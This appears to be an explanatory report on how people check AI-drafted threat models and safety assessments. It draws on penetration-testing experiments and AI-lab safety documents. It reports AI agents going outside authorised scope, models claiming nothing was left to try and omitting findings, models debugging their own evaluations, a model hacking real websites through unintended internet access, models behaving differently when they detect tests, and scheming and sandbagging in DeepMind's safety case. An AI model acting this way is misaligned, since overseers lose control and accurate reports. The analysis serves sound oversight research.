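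### When the draft is nearly complete

The model's result changes as AI improves. If the AI finds 95% of the issues and everything else stays the same, draft-first review finds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or slightly over 0.95 of them, compared with 0.85 for a person working alone. The bank should then use the draft.

However, the draft would lack five of the 100 issues, and the reviewer would add fewer than one of them. The final analysis would be good, but almost entirely because the draft was good. If she searched independently and found those five as easily as any others, she would find about four of them, and the merged list would contain 99.

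A reviewer may have more trouble finding the hazards that a strong model misses, because these are more likely to be hard ones. She will miss some of them for the same reason the model did. If both work from a system description that doesn't mention the contractors, both lists will omit them, even if she writes hers first, without seeing the model's.

In the formula for independent listing, Siddique assumes that everyone's knowledge overlaps on 30% of the issues and that everyone misses 40% of those together, or 12% of all issues. With three people and an AI, the final analysis leaves out 12.1%, so almost all of its omissions are issues that everyone misses. Ten more people with the same blind spots would reduce the total by about a tenth of a percentage point.

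These percentages are also invented, but engineers have long known the problem from machines. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. The designers had meant the systems to be independent but had not kept their electrical cables apart. Similarly, two threat lists written from the same incomplete system description can miss the same threats, even if the bank keeps the writers from seeing each other's work.

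The two lists are usefully independent only if they draw on different sources of knowledge. Siddique divides safety competence into knowledge of the technology, knowledge of standards, experience of how systems fail in use, understanding of the particular setting, and judgment about risk. No single professional is likely to be best at all five. At the bank, the person who schedules the contractors' shifts may know nothing about language models or threat modelling but would still put the contractors on the list.

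## What changed when penetration testers worked with a language model

A penetration tester attacks a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. The owner says in advance which machines the tester may attack, and the tester reports each weakness with evidence.

When several testers attack identical copies of one system, researchers can see whether those who use the same language model also miss the same things. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, ran such a comparison with 40 testers. They paired people with similar experience and randomly chose one member of each pair who could use a language model, while the other could not. Each tester had eight hours, a separate copy of the same network, one starting address and a statement of what they were allowed to test. One part of the network faced the internet, and testers could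 reach the three internal parts only by breaking in further.

The testers used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers chose this model partly because it could do authorised security work without frequent safety interruptions. Stronger models existed when the paper appeared in November 2026, so the results don't show the most that an assisted tester could do.

### Most testers found more

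The researchers checked the claims in every report against the evidence and accepted only distinct results that the tester had demonstrated.

| | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average findings per tester | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median findings per tester | 14 | 2 |
| Average findings rated High or Critical | 9.4 | 4.1 |
| Average number of assets with a finding | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Testers with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
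| Distinct findings by the whole group | 104 | 62 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with the language model made more findings. If the language model narrowed anyone's search, its help usually more than made up for that. In Siddique's model, assistance leaves people worse off than working alone, and these results are good evidence against expecting that. However, these testers started with a goal and an unexplored network, while the bank's reviewer starts with a finished list.

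The assisted testers covered more assets mainly because more of them reached the internal network. Testers who reached it covered about eight assets on average, with or without the model, while those who didn't covered fewer than two. Someone working without the model earned the highest individual score, which weighted findings by severity.

Yu and colleagues also had the model attack the network by itself. It made 22 findings, more than the average assisted tester, but none on the internal network. It kept working on an application that yielded many findings but no way further in. One human tester got stuck on the same application, told the model to try another, and got inside. This was a single run, so it can't show how often the model would get stuck. Anyone who judged the run by its 22 findings would have thought it thorough, but the model found nothing in three of the network's four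 parts.

### Individual and collective coverage

**Individual coverage** is the share of a system's weaknesses that one tester finds. **Collective coverage** is the share that at least one member of a group finds, so it also depends on how much the members' findings overlap.

Testers who used the model made 2.7 times as many findings per person as those who didn't, but as a group they made only about two thirds more distinct findings. The 20 assisted testers made 306 findings, many of them repeats. On average, 2.9 testers made each distinct finding, compared with 1.8 in the unassisted group.

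Some of that overlap is unavoidable, because testers who find more will repeat each other more often. The researchers' full catalogue had 128 findings. If each tester had drawn their group's average number at random from it, then by a rough calculation the assisted testers would have made about 118 distinct findings and the unassisted testers about 76. Each group actually made 14 fewer. These totals therefore don't show that the model increased overlap beyond what finding more would have caused anyway.

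The routes they took are better evidence. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the same entry point. Two of the three unassisted testers who got inside used a different entry point, where no assisted tester succeeded. Only one assisted tester's model tried it, on the tester's explicit instructions. When that attempt failed, the model got in through the more common entry point.

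The popular entry point may have been the easiest, and three unassisted testers are too few for a firm comparison. Still, the 20 people using the same model tried the second entry point only once in total, and adding another 20 might not have led to a much closer examination of it.

The unassisted group also made 16 findings that no assisted tester made, and 11 of these were High or Critical. A group with far more findings can therefore still miss serious weaknesses that another group finds. The 16 findings don't measure harm from the model, though, because any two groups of testers would differ somewhat, and the assisted group had 58 findings of its own.

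The two groups together reported 120 of the catalogue's 128 findings, so the other eight came only from the model's solo run. None of the 20 people who used the same model for the same network reported them.

### How people directed the model

All 20 assisted testers began by giving the model the whole task, along with its goal and the authorised scope. They then intervened 1,131 times in total, between 8 and 182 times each.

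Almost half of the interventions (544) told the model what to do next, and 243 restricted or stopped it. Only 40 corrected an error, an average of two per tester in eight hours. The model continued on the same path after 65% of all interventions and switched to another after 31%. In the remaining 4%, it added a new line of investigation while keeping the old one.

Nobody counted the errors the model made during the work, so the 40 corrections can't be converted into a correction rate. The final reports give some idea of what the testers missed. All 20 testers used the model to prepare them, and the researchers rejected 25.5% of the 411 claims, some because they lacked evidence and others because they weren't separate findings. Unassisted testers also overclaimed, and about 19% of their 139 claims were rejected. The rejection rate was only moderately higher with the model, but the researchers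 had about four times as many bad claims to remove.

More than half of the interventions came after the model had stopped to wait for an answer. By then it had often described its findings and proposed next steps, so the tester was responding to a draft of the plan. In one such case, the model reported that it had exhausted the attack paths it had tried. The tester asked for a broader search, and the model found another way in and reached the internal network. In another, the model reported that no viable opportunities remained, and the tester accepted this and stopped.

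We can't know whether the second tester would have succeeded by continuing. A model's report that nothing is left to try is weak evidence about approaches the model hasn't tried. If the bank's reviewer asks the model whether any threats are missing and it answers no, she has learned little about the contractors.

Testers who intervened more tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.70), though a tester who is making progress also has more to respond to. In one session, the model also corrected the tester, flagging that they had misread information about the network, and the tester changed later tests as a result.

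The reports also left out results the model had already found. One tester reminded it to check for earlier results, and another asked it to review its reports for completeness. Both times, the model checked its records and found results it had omitted. Other reports contained wrong entries. One described a suspected weakness as an account takeover, although nobody had demonstrated one, and another attributed a real result to the wrong machine.

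Asking about omissions worked because the missing results were in the model's records. The bank's contractors wouldn't be.

### Tests outside the authorised scope

The assisted testers went outside the scope far more often. Fifteen of the 20 tested at least one forbidden target, compared with two of the 20 unassisted testers. The assisted group took 505 out-of-scope actions, and the unassisted group took eight. Four people accounted for 87% of the 505, but even without them and their partners, 11 of the 16 remaining assisted testers went out of scope, compared with two of the 16 remaining unassisted testers.

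In one session, the model listed a forbidden network among its suggestions, and the tester selected it, which the model treated as permission. The model later identified the network as outside the original scope but continued because the tester had approved it. The tester's approval was a commission error that overrode a correct scope. In another session, the tester prohibited some targets that the model had proposed, and the model left them alone. A third model refused to test forbidden networks, but out-of-scope actions followed later in the session.

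People in the field want humans involved partly to prevent this. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all of whom answered from internet addresses in mainland China. Of the respondents, 85% would keep a person involved even if a model could do all the technical work, and about two thirds of that group gave control of risks and safety boundaries as a reason. But a person was involved in all 15 assisted sessions that went out of scope.

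The survey also suggests that the problem grows as people delegate more. Among the 60 respondents who usually gave the model a goal and let it choose the steps, 43% listed straying outside boundaries among their most frequent problems, compared with 6% to 26% in the groups that delegated less. Yu and colleagues recommend technical controls that block forbidden actions, so that safety doesn't depend on someone noticing each one.

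At the bank, a reviewer could approve a good scope and the audit could still go beyond it. The experiment doesn't test how well she would review the scope, because people supplied the authorised scope and nobody had to find a gap in one written by AI. The study also used only one network and one model. Its catalogue contains only weaknesses that somebody found, so it can't show what share of all the weaknesses anyone found.

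### Threat lists checked with a model's advice

Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, studied a task closer to the reviewer's. In a pilot experiment, they gave 41 master's students lists of threats to two software systems and asked which were realistic. Ten of the threats were real and ten were bogus. In one bogus threat, a stranger changed code that the system's settings protected.

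The researchers divided the students into four groups. Some could ask GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for advice. Some had a data flow diagram, which shows how information moves through a system. The last column below is the sum of the real threats each group accepted and the bogus ones it rejected.

| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgments, out of 20 |
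|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Model and diagram | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with the model accepted more of the real threats, but also more of the false ones. The model alone barely improved their overall results, and students with both kinds of help did little better than guessing. Every student with the model took its first piece of advice. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger experiment. Almost half of those using the model were also new to security.

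If the bank's reviewer asked a second model to check each of the 40 threats, she might similarly be less likely to delete a real one and more likely to keep the entry about closing accounts. The experiment doesn't show whether she would add the contractors, because the students only judged threats that were already listed.

Mbaka and Tuma planned to repeat the experiment with practitioners, but the full results don't appear to have been published. In slides from a talk, *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive*, Mbaka (2025) summarises a later four-group experiment under the title "Less is more". Some extra material was no better than none, and adding more didn't help. Mbaka doesn't give the number of participants or identify them as practitioners, so we can't tell from the slides how professionals would perform.

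In a related experiment without AI advice, *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 98 students judge a mixture of real and fabricated threats. For students who had a sequence diagram, which shows the order of steps in a system, also having a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they did. Giving the bank's reviewer another document won't necessarily improve her judgment of the threats on her list.

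However, people don't always accept security advice from a machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, each with a recommendation labelled as the work of either a human expert or an AI. The students tended to disagree with the recommendations labelled as AI.

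Mbaka and Tuma's students had asked the model for help themselves, which may explain why they were less sceptical. Scepticism wouldn't necessarily make a reviewer more accurate, since she might also delete real threats.

### Help with an unfamiliar program

Reverse engineers work out what a program does when they don't have its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues had 24 novices and 24 experts do this for two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. Participants explained each program in writing, and the researchers scored the explanations out of eight.

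Novices earned points about twice as fast with the model, matching the experts' speed. The experts gained little. As in the network test, the model seems to have helped weaker performers get past obstacles that had stopped them.

The model also misled three participants, who reported a security flaw it had invented. They had spent more than three times as long as average on the code concerned. Overall, though, the model didn't increase the number of explanations with a misunderstanding, which was ten with its help and ten without, out of 96. Participants who asked the model to look for flaws tended to score lower, but people who were already struggling may have asked more often.

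Participants who added more names and notes to the code by hand tended to understand it better, but the experiment found no such relationship for names and notes the model added. The most useful pattern was to read the model's summary of a piece of code and then rename that code by hand. Reviewers might similarly learn more by rewriting a threat in their own words than by approving the model's wording, although nobody in this experiment reviewed threats.

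Participants who put all their questions to the model on their first visit to a piece of code understood programs faster than the others, which complicates the case for making people work alone first. Early help may be useful for understanding material, but it doesn't necessarily help people notice what the explanation leaves out. One expert said that relying too much on the model "sometimes... caused me to miss important details".

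### One reviewer or several

A small study by Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gives another hint that people with access to language models give more similar answers. Eleven master's students did security exercises without a model, and ten others could use one. The students with a model were more accurate on routine questions, such as whether an email was a scam. In an exercise that matched defences to threats, they all gave the same answer for two of the four defences. In the group without a model, at most slightly over half of the students gave the same answer for any defence.

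Agreement is good when the answer is right, and the students may have influenced each other because they were in discussion groups. Still, this result and the shared route into Yu's network suggest that each person's coverage can widen while different people's coverage becomes more alike.

Suppose the bank's system has 100 weaknesses, and two testers working without a model find 20 each. If four are on both lists, the pair finds 36. With a model, each finds 40, but 32 are on both lists, so the pair finds 48. The pair finds more with the model, but the second tester adds only eight weaknesses to the first tester's list, down from 16.

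If the bank can afford only one tester, it should care mostly about individual coverage. Yu's results support giving that tester the model, with firm technical limits on what it can attack. The same reasoning could apply to a scope reviewer who would otherwise miss most of the threats.

Overlap matters more when the bank pays for a second opinion. Two reviewers who use the same model may agree because they both checked the system well, or because they both relied on the model and missed the same gap. A second reviewer who works without the model might find fewer problems in total but more of the ones the first reviewer missed. Yu and colleagues didn't test pairs in which only one reviewer used the model, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

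Overlap can also matter across organisations. If ten banks each hire a different auditor and all ten auditors use the same model, each bank may get a better audit than it would have without it. But all ten audits could omit the contractors, and a criminal who learned to exploit that gap at one bank could try the same attack at the other nine.

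## How AI laboratories use models in safety assessments, and what reviewers corrected

AI laboratories publish two main kinds of document about the safety of their models. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its capabilities and safety tests. A risk report assesses the danger from a company's models as of a given date. Models now help produce both kinds of document, and they can choose what to test, build the tests, read the results and review the written report.

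A mistake has a different effect in each job. If the bank lets a model choose what to test, the model may leave out the contractors. If a model builds the tests badly, refund fraud is on the list but the test can't detect it. If a model misreads the results, it may mistake a successful attack for a failed one. If a model reviews the final report badly, the report may mislead the bank's directors even though the work was sound.

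Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a news article from August 2026, reports that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic's failures are therefore easier to find than other companies', but they aren't necessarily more common.

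### Who writes the list of situations

Anthropic's broadest test of model behaviour is an automated behavioural audit, in which one model tests another. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, explains that people write about 1,150 descriptions of situations. An investigator model then acts out a situation with the target model. It can write the target's instructions, play the user, invent tool results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A separate judge model scores the target's behaviour on about 30 qualities, including honesty. Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each target model, or about two per description.

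The list of descriptions is the audit's scope. People choose it, one model builds tests from it, and another reads the results. Suppose the bank tested its agent this way, and every description involved a customer or a fraudster. The investigator could generate hundreds of refund tricks, but nothing in the list would lead it to consider the contractors. Even adding the contractors to the list might not help much, because they read the chat logs without talking to the agent.

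Running more sessions tests the listed situations more thoroughly but doesn't reveal the missing ones. Auditors can look for those by comparing the audit with evidence from elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also draws on trial use inside and outside the company. Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs, tested the model too. If any of them found a kind of behaviour missing from the audit's descriptions, Anthropic could add it. But such comparisons can't establish the list's recall, for the reason Siddique gives about hazard lists.

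Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a stronger claim about another list in its section on misalignment, which roughly means a model behaving in ways that its developers or other reasonable people would object to. The section covers eight routes to catastrophe. For example, a model might sabotage safety research, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's systems. One of the section's main claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient".

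Two commentators dispute this. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that if a company lists eight dangers and prepares for them, its success with those eight is weak evidence about a ninth, and would be better evidence if it hadn't prepared for them. Mowshowitz also objects that the section excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, although recent failures at OpenAI had mostly caused harm incidentally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the case for the list's completeness unsatisfying, interpreting it as essentially that Anthropic tried its best to think of routes and found these.

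Probably no one could prove such a list complete. A company could still make its claim of completeness easier to judge by publishing how it searched, who took part and what outsiders added. Neither commentator attributes the eight routes to a model, so their criticism applies to any list of dangers, whoever drafted it.

### The contractors that the risk report left out

In August, Anthropic disclosed a gap much like the bank's. The company runs programs called classifiers that detect and block attempts to get help with biological weapons. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges in those eleven months.

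A software setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a record of the conversations that the classifiers would have flagged. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It adds that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026.

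Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in February, while the filters were still off. The company now admits that this report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has also raised its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. Checking the safeguards on every channel the report considered would not have revealed that the human feedback platforms had none.

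Neither The Next Web nor the passages it quotes from the risk report attribute the omission to an AI-drafted scope, so we can't use the case to estimate how often people miss gaps in a model's draft. However, the case shows that a company whose staff work on these risks full time can leave tens of thousands of people out of an assessment.

An outside tip revealed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which gives a program access to a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. The company contained that access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took customer data or the files that make up a model.

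Anthropic concluded from the missing filters that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The bank should draw the same conclusion if it discovers the contractors late. Adding them to the list fixes one gap, but their late discovery is also evidence that the original search was too narrow.

### Models that repair their own tests

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 system card reports that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that ran its own evaluations, to analyse the results and to fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warns that a misaligned model could use this work to influence the tools that measure it. It adds that as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

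Anthropic gives two reasons for thinking the risk was small with Opus 4.6. It believes its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it found no evidence of such goals in this model. The second reason is partly circular, because the model had helped to repair software that produced some of the evidence. But the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on that software, because outside organisations also tested the model and Anthropic's researchers examined its internal activity.

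Both reasons concern deliberate sabotage, but a model with no hidden goals can still make mistakes. Suppose one of the bank's refund tests keeps crashing, and a model fixes it by removing the line that checks whether money left the account. The test now runs and reports no fraud. A reviewer can see the change, so this is a wrong entry rather than a gap, but she'll recognise the mistake only if she knows what the deleted line did. The bank would have to question her about the changes she approved to find out whether she understood them.

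Anthropic doesn't report how many of the model's changes its staff rejected or later reversed, so outsiders can't calculate a correction rate. Staff have more model-written code to review than before. The Next Web reported that by August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production software. That covers much more than evaluation software, where Claude's share could be higher or lower.

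Faults in a test can also go unnoticed for a long time. Mowshowitz points to an Anthropic evaluation in which a model had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times. In three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz doesn't blame a model for the faulty setup, but the episode weakens the assumption that staff would soon notice if a model did break a test.

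### Models that read the results

After discovering the missing filters, Anthropic needed to know whether any contractor had sought help with a biological weapon. No team could read 133 million exchanges, so the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message a person had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Number that staff are reported to have read |
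|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few of the conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

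This was a document review in which a model sorted the material and people read a small selection. The Next Web doesn't mention any check of the exchanges that Sonnet 5 didn't flag, so we don't know what share of the harmful ones it caught. An ordinary elusion test, in which staff read a random sample of the unflagged exchanges, wouldn't have helped much. If they had read 1,500 and found nothing harmful, up to about 0.2% of the rest could still have been harmful, at 95% confidence. That is roughly 270,000 exchanges out of 133 million.

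The red-teaming exercises could have provided a better test, because people in those conversations were deliberately trying to get dangerous answers. If Anthropic counted the conversations in which they asked for harmful biological information, it could calculate the share that Sonnet 5 flagged. That share might overstate how often Sonnet 5 would flag real attackers, who would probably ask less openly than testers.

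In the automated behavioural audits, the judge's scores are harder to interpret if the model under test realises it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November. An investigator model with tools for examining internal activity reviewed each audit transcript. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the model under test had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a concrete choice.

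Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts. Among earlier models, Opus 5.5 did so on 36%, Mythos 5.1 on 35% and Opus 5 on 32%. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate the direction or size of the effect that awareness of being tested has on the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the audit can cover a situation without revealing what the model would do in real use. The 43% is also based on one model's interpretation of another's internal activity, so it could be too high or too low.

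### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic has also had Claude review its written assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, and the misalignment section of the August risk report both include such a review. For the August review, an instance of Mythos 5 could search the company's Slack channels, code and internal documents. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the model took 24 minutes.

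Claude began by acknowledging its conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It judged the section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- The report relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but this had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
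- Anthropic had redacted the whole of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Claude argued that the company could have published an abstracted version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it released the report anyway. Telling readers about the faults was valuable, but identifying a fault does not fix it. If the bank's reviewer attached a note about the contractors to the threat model but approved the list unchanged, the testers might still write no test for the contractors.

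Claude could compare the draft with private discussions, and it revealed that senior staff had argued about whether to raise the risk rating, which an outsider with only the draft couldn't have found out. However, Anthropic had asked whether the draft reflected what the company knew, and answering that question can't uncover a danger that nobody at the company has recorded. The review was also part of the misalignment section, so it didn't check the account of biological weapons.

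Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It judges how transparent and verifiable the documents are, and doesn't evaluate the models directly. This helps readers check a company's claims, but a company can be completely open about what it examined and still have left its contractors out of the assessment.

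### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI, reviewed the part of the February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR agreed with this conclusion but did not think the report gave enough evidence for it. Its agreement was based partly on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

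Anthropic relied heavily on its employees' opinions because Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the point where the company could no longer easily rule out the danger. In the system card, Anthropic reports that none of the 16 staff it surveyed thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher. METR thought the survey results in the risk report were weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

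A reviewer could find that miscount by comparing the summary with the answers. METR also found that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that models could greatly speed up research before they could do all of it, and that this could also contribute to the danger. Even a perfect survey might not have revealed this omission, because the question was too narrow, as in Shin's experiment with the chest scans.

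METR wrote its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Anthropic's later documents do discuss how much AI has accelerated its research. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, though Anthropic could have had other reasons. In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained doubling in pace.

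The company's tests had also become less useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it was less confident in its August assessment of its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". When every new model gets nearly full marks, a reviewer can't tell from the scores whether the latest is much more capable than the last. She has to rely more on people's judgments, which are harder to check.

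In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low. It disagreed about how far the July models had come, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. With so much uncertainty about whether the speed-up had reached a doubling, METR and Anthropic could reasonably disagree, but METR's judgment means the warning may have come too late.

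METR's staff also reviewed the section on misalignment, but with less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes that work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's feedback. The terms were somewhat different for the earlier review of Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), in which the company showed METR the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate.

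A reviewer who sees only a report can find weak arguments in it but is unlikely to discover a channel the report doesn't mention. Outside reviewers also have their own scopes. These METR reviews of the February and August reports covered research automation or misalignment, but not biological weapons, so it would be unfair to say METR missed the contractors. But a bank that advertised an outside review of its refund system shouldn't let customers assume the reviewer also checked who reads the chat logs.

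### Objections to Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had only the company's public documents and limited contact with its staff.

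DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both a basic awareness of its own situation and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled people. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed tests of these abilities, so DeepMind concluded that it lacked at least one of them and could not cause such harm. If severe harm is possible without expert stealth, failing the stealth tests is not enough to rule it out.

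The reviewers offered two examples of severe harm that had happened without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single change went out through a privileged channel, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it.

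These examples weaken DeepMind's claim that normal oversight stops people from causing severe harm, but they were accidents. A model trying to cause harm would still have to get its change accepted, which might take some stealth, though perhaps not an expert's. DeepMind's paper hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers set the financial threshold at $1 billion. Estimated losses in the CrowdStrike example were $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but Knight Capital's losses were less than half the threshold, so that example doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition.

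Barrett and colleagues also developed three longer counter-arguments. The first is that the tests can't support the conclusion, because they cover a narrow set of tasks and DeepMind hasn't shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. The second is that the company relies too much on human oversight. AI systems can work faster than employees and produce more than people can realistically review, and reviewers are prone to automation bias. The third is that testing a product is never enough in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies also have to show that their working methods and organisation are safe.

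The reviewers also found the scope unclear. The safety case covered "internal deployment", but they couldn't tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether the safety case covered a person misusing a model that was also scheming, or harm from simple mistakes. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the document in deciding to release the model. If it was only a research exercise, some of these omissions matter much less.

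The DeepMind review doesn't suggest that a model drafted the safety case, so it doesn't measure how well people correct AI drafts. It does give some idea of how much effort a serious search can take. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on one argument about one model, and they still called their assessment limited. They recommend that reviewers work out how a system could cause harm before seeing the developer's analysis, so that the analysis doesn't influence them, but all six had read DeepMind's paper before the group began its own list.

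## Setting the order of work and checking a draft for gaps

All six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had read the company's analysis before they listed dangers of their own. The bank can avoid this by settling the order of work before anyone asks a model for a draft. For an agent that handles customers' money, a sensible procedure would be:

1. A colleague of the reviewer makes an inventory of the agent's components, the data that flows between them and the people who can reach that data.
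2. The reviewer writes her own list of threats and saves a dated copy.
3. The model drafts its list without seeing hers.
4. The colleague merges the lists, keeping every threat on either one unless there is evidence against it.
5. The reviewer compares the merged list with the inventory and writes a reason for everything the audit won't test.
6. She runs past incidents through the list.
7. She spends a fixed number of hours looking for more threats, without editing the ones she has.
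8. A second model checks the list and, separately, each reason for leaving something out.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Experiments give some support to writing a list before seeing the model's. The case for using the inventory and the incidents rests mostly on reasoning about how gaps arise.

### Choosing who lists first

The bank could have the reviewer start from the model's draft, write a list independently, or write a list that the model then challenges. The costs below are rough guesses for a system of this size.

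| Order of work | Cost | When it is worth it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft-first review | One reviewer for a day | The stakes are low or time is very short | She rewords many threats and adds none |
| Independent listing | One reviewer for two days and a colleague for one | A missed threat could do serious harm | Threats that were on only one list vanish in the merge |
| Human list, then a challenge from the model | One reviewer for a day and a half | She knows the system well but has no colleague to help | The model mostly rewords her threats |

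Siddique's model ranks draft-first review last when there is enough time, but its values are invented. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) gives better evidence that time matters. In the experiment, 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay recommending a decision, using a set of documents of mixed reliability. Some could use a language model from the start, others only in the last third of the time, and others not at all.

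People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. The longer deadline substantially improved the essays of those who began alone but made little difference to the others. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed between the groups, so the bank can't rely on its reviewer to notice which order suits her.

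A reviewer with only an hour should probably start from the AI draft, but one with two days should begin without it. If she opens the draft on the first morning, a third day may not help much. For a threat model, nobody knows how much time makes it better to start without the draft.

Reviewers who start from a machine's opinion don't always defer to it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acted as second readers of breast images that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. Their odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Final decisions were still less accurate when the AI read first, but that comparison doesn't adjust for the AI having been less accurate than the radiologists as a first reader.

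*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who saw a model's diagnoses first with clinicians who wrote their own first. The first group scored 85% overall and the second 82%, which did not differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the first group did better by about nine percentage points. The model alone scored at least as well as either group, so being swayed by it usually did no harm.

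Writing first also took slightly longer, at 688 seconds per case compared with 631, though the difference could be due to chance. When the six clinicians who hadn't followed the instructions were excluded, writing first took 723 seconds, or 15% longer. The bank should expect a larger increase, because a clinician has to study the case in either order, while a reviewer with a draft can skip writing a list.

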